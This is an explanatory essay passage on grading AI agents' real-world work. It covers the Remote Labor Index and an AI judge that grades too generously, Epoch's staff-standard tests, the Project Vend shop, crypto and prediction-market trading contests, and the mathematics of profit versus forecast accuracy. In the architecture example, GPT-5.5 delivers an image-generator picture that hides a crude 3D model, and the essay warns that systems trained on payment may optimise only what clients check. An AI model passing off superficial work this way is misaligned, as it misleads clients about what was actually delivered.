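But unlike a real client, the evaluators don't go on to use the floor plan or publish the animation, so in 11 minutes they may miss faults that a client would find later. A client can also be more lenient. Someone with a small budget might be happy with a cheap logo that is worse than the professional's, but that logo fails on the RLI. Clients can also ask for changes, whereas the agents get no chance to revise their work.

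The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is weaker evidence of reliability than Mazeika and colleagues suggest, because almost every deliverable failed in 2025. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of deliverables at random would have agreed 94.2% of the time. High agreement would be stronger evidence now that the best agent passes 41% of the time, since chance alone would produce only about 52% agreement. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex.

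The automation rate also has no human baseline like METR's 68% acceptance rate for human-written code. Evaluators would probably reject some of a second professional's work if they compared it with the first's, so a perfect agent might score well below 100%.

It would be faster and cheaper to have an AI system judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and set its threshold so that it matched the human verdicts on four earlier agents. On newer models it was much too generous:

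| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's generous grading to the difficulty of inspecting the work, which requires opening the files in professional software and using that software well.

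One architecture project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, but the picture it delivered came from an image generator and would have impressed anyone who looked at nothing else.

A real payment might not have exposed this. A client who paid on seeing the picture would have rewarded the fake, and nobody would have found the fault until a builder needed the model. Such a payment is an early grade, given before anyone has used the work, and refunds, complaints and repeat orders are better evidence of its quality. This matters more if developers train a system to get paid, because it may learn to improve whatever the client checks before paying.

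### How much of a job the projects cover

The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve physical labor, teamwork or talking to the client. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The index therefore excludes some work that would most naturally be graded by a later outcome.

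Brand and Burnham reviewed the RLI alongside OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents. They considered the RLI's tasks the most realistic in origin, since experts made up the tasks for the other two benchmarks. But all three give the system a complete written request and grade a single response, while in most jobs much of the effort goes into finding out what is wanted, locating the right files and responding to criticism. They thought the lack of context was less of a problem for the RLI, because freelancers often start with little. They concluded that even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, and that workers would instead spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

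They also pointed out that the team paid freelancers an average of only $41 for an old work sample. That may not have been enough for the freelancers to reconstruct the brief with all the details that made the original job difficult.

The time a project takes a professional is a poor guide to whether an AI system can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as the professionals' working time rose, so it could not express the scores as a task length, which METR had done for code. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they could finish in minutes some illustrations that would take a person hours.

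Epoch AI has since tested models on its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models have to gather context themselves and are held to the standard Epoch expects of its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. But a deliverable can meet most of the criteria and still be unusable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the employee standard.

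Epoch is closer to a real client than the RLI's evaluators, because it needs this kind of work and knows what it would do with the result. But it is one small research organisation, and it was not deciding whether to pay. A stricter trial would randomly send real customers either an AI system's work or a professional's, let them refuse it, and count refunds and repeat orders over the following months.

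### A shop run by Claude

In Project Vend, customers did decide whether to pay. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people moved the goods. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

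The records of how Claude lost $200 in a single month are better evidence of poor judgment than the loss itself, which could have been bad luck. They show that Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. These decisions would have been bad whatever the demand for snacks.

For a second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, gave the shopkeeper better tools, and required it to check costs before quoting a price. In December 2025 it reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Because the model, the tools and the rules had all changed, the profits don't show which change helped. In a version of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, reporters persuaded the AI to give away much of its stock, including a games console, and it ended more than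 $1,000 in the red. A shopkeeper's profit depends on its customers as well as its skill, and these customers were trying to make the AI fail.

### Trading contests

When an AI system trades in financial markets, its profit or loss serves as a grade, and no one has to judge its work. In the first season of Alpha Arena, which the research company Nof1 ran from 17 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 of real money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and DeepSeek's model gained 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, with GPT-5 last.

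How long would such a contest have to run to show skill? Traders often use the Sharpe ratio, *S*, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. If returns in different periods are independent, the average return over *T* years is *S*√*T* standard errors above zero. Reaching two standard errors therefore takes

*T* = (2 / *S*)² years

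A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good, needs four years to reach the threshold. Reaching it in 17 days would require a ratio above 9. The contest was also less informative than six separate tests, because all the models traded the same few currencies over the same days. A model that borrowed heavily and happened to bet in the direction prices moved would have looked very skilled.

Large losses are slightly more informative, since a model that borrows enough to lose more than half its money in 17 days is managing risk badly, even if its forecasts are sound. But the contest can't show that Qwen was the best trader. In the next contest, on US shares, Qwen lost money and an unreleased model from xAI came first.

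Prediction Arena gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the betting exchange Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost money, between 16% and 31%. In parallel trading on Polymarket, the same models lost about 1% on average. The difference probably has less to do with forecasting skill than with which bets they chose, what the trades cost and luck, and 57 days is too short to separate those three.

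### What a profit measures

A forecaster makes money from a betting market only by disagreeing with the price in the right direction. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, its price is *m*, and the event's true probability is π. With fees and other trading costs of *c* per contract, a buyer's expected profit is

π − *m* − *c*

A forecaster who always agrees with an accurate market can have an excellent Brier score and no profit. A forecaster can also make a profit with a poor Brier score. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and the true probability is 60%. A forecaster who says 90% has a much larger error than the market, but still buys the contract and has an expected gain of 10 cents before costs, the same as a forecaster who correctly says 60%.

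The overconfident forecaster gets into trouble when deciding how much to bet. A common rule for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the Kelly criterion, tells a buyer with probability *p* to stake this share of their money:

(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

The two forecasters make the same purchases, but the accurate one stakes 20% of its money each time and the overconfident one 80%. If both start with $1,000 and six out of ten such bets win, the accurate forecaster ends with $1,223 and the overconfident one with $54, before costs.

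Under this rule, each outcome multiplies the bettor's money by

probability the forecaster gave to the outcome / market price of the outcome

The logarithm of the ratio of the final balance to the starting balance is therefore the total amount by which the forecaster beat the market on the logarithmic score. Profit and accuracy measure the same thing only if there are no costs, the forecaster bets on every question under this rule, and its trades don't move the price. In practice, a trader can skip most questions, a large buy order pushes the price up, and a fast program can profit from speed rather than foresight by buying after news breaks but before the price reacts.

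Trading costs also make skill harder to detect. If a contract costs 50 cents and has a 55% true probability of paying out, the expected profit reaches two standard errors after about 400 independent bets of equal size. Trading costs of 2 cents per contract reduce the expected profit from 5 cents to 3 but leave the random variation unchanged, so it takes about 1,100 bets.

Founders of AI trading and forecasting companies sometimes announce large profits. People whose systems lost money rarely publicise it, so these reports are selected cases, and the best of many results can be ahead mostly because of luck. To judge such a report, a reader would need to know how many other accounts and strategies the founder had tried, and to see every trade, with its costs, from an account the founder had named before the first bet.
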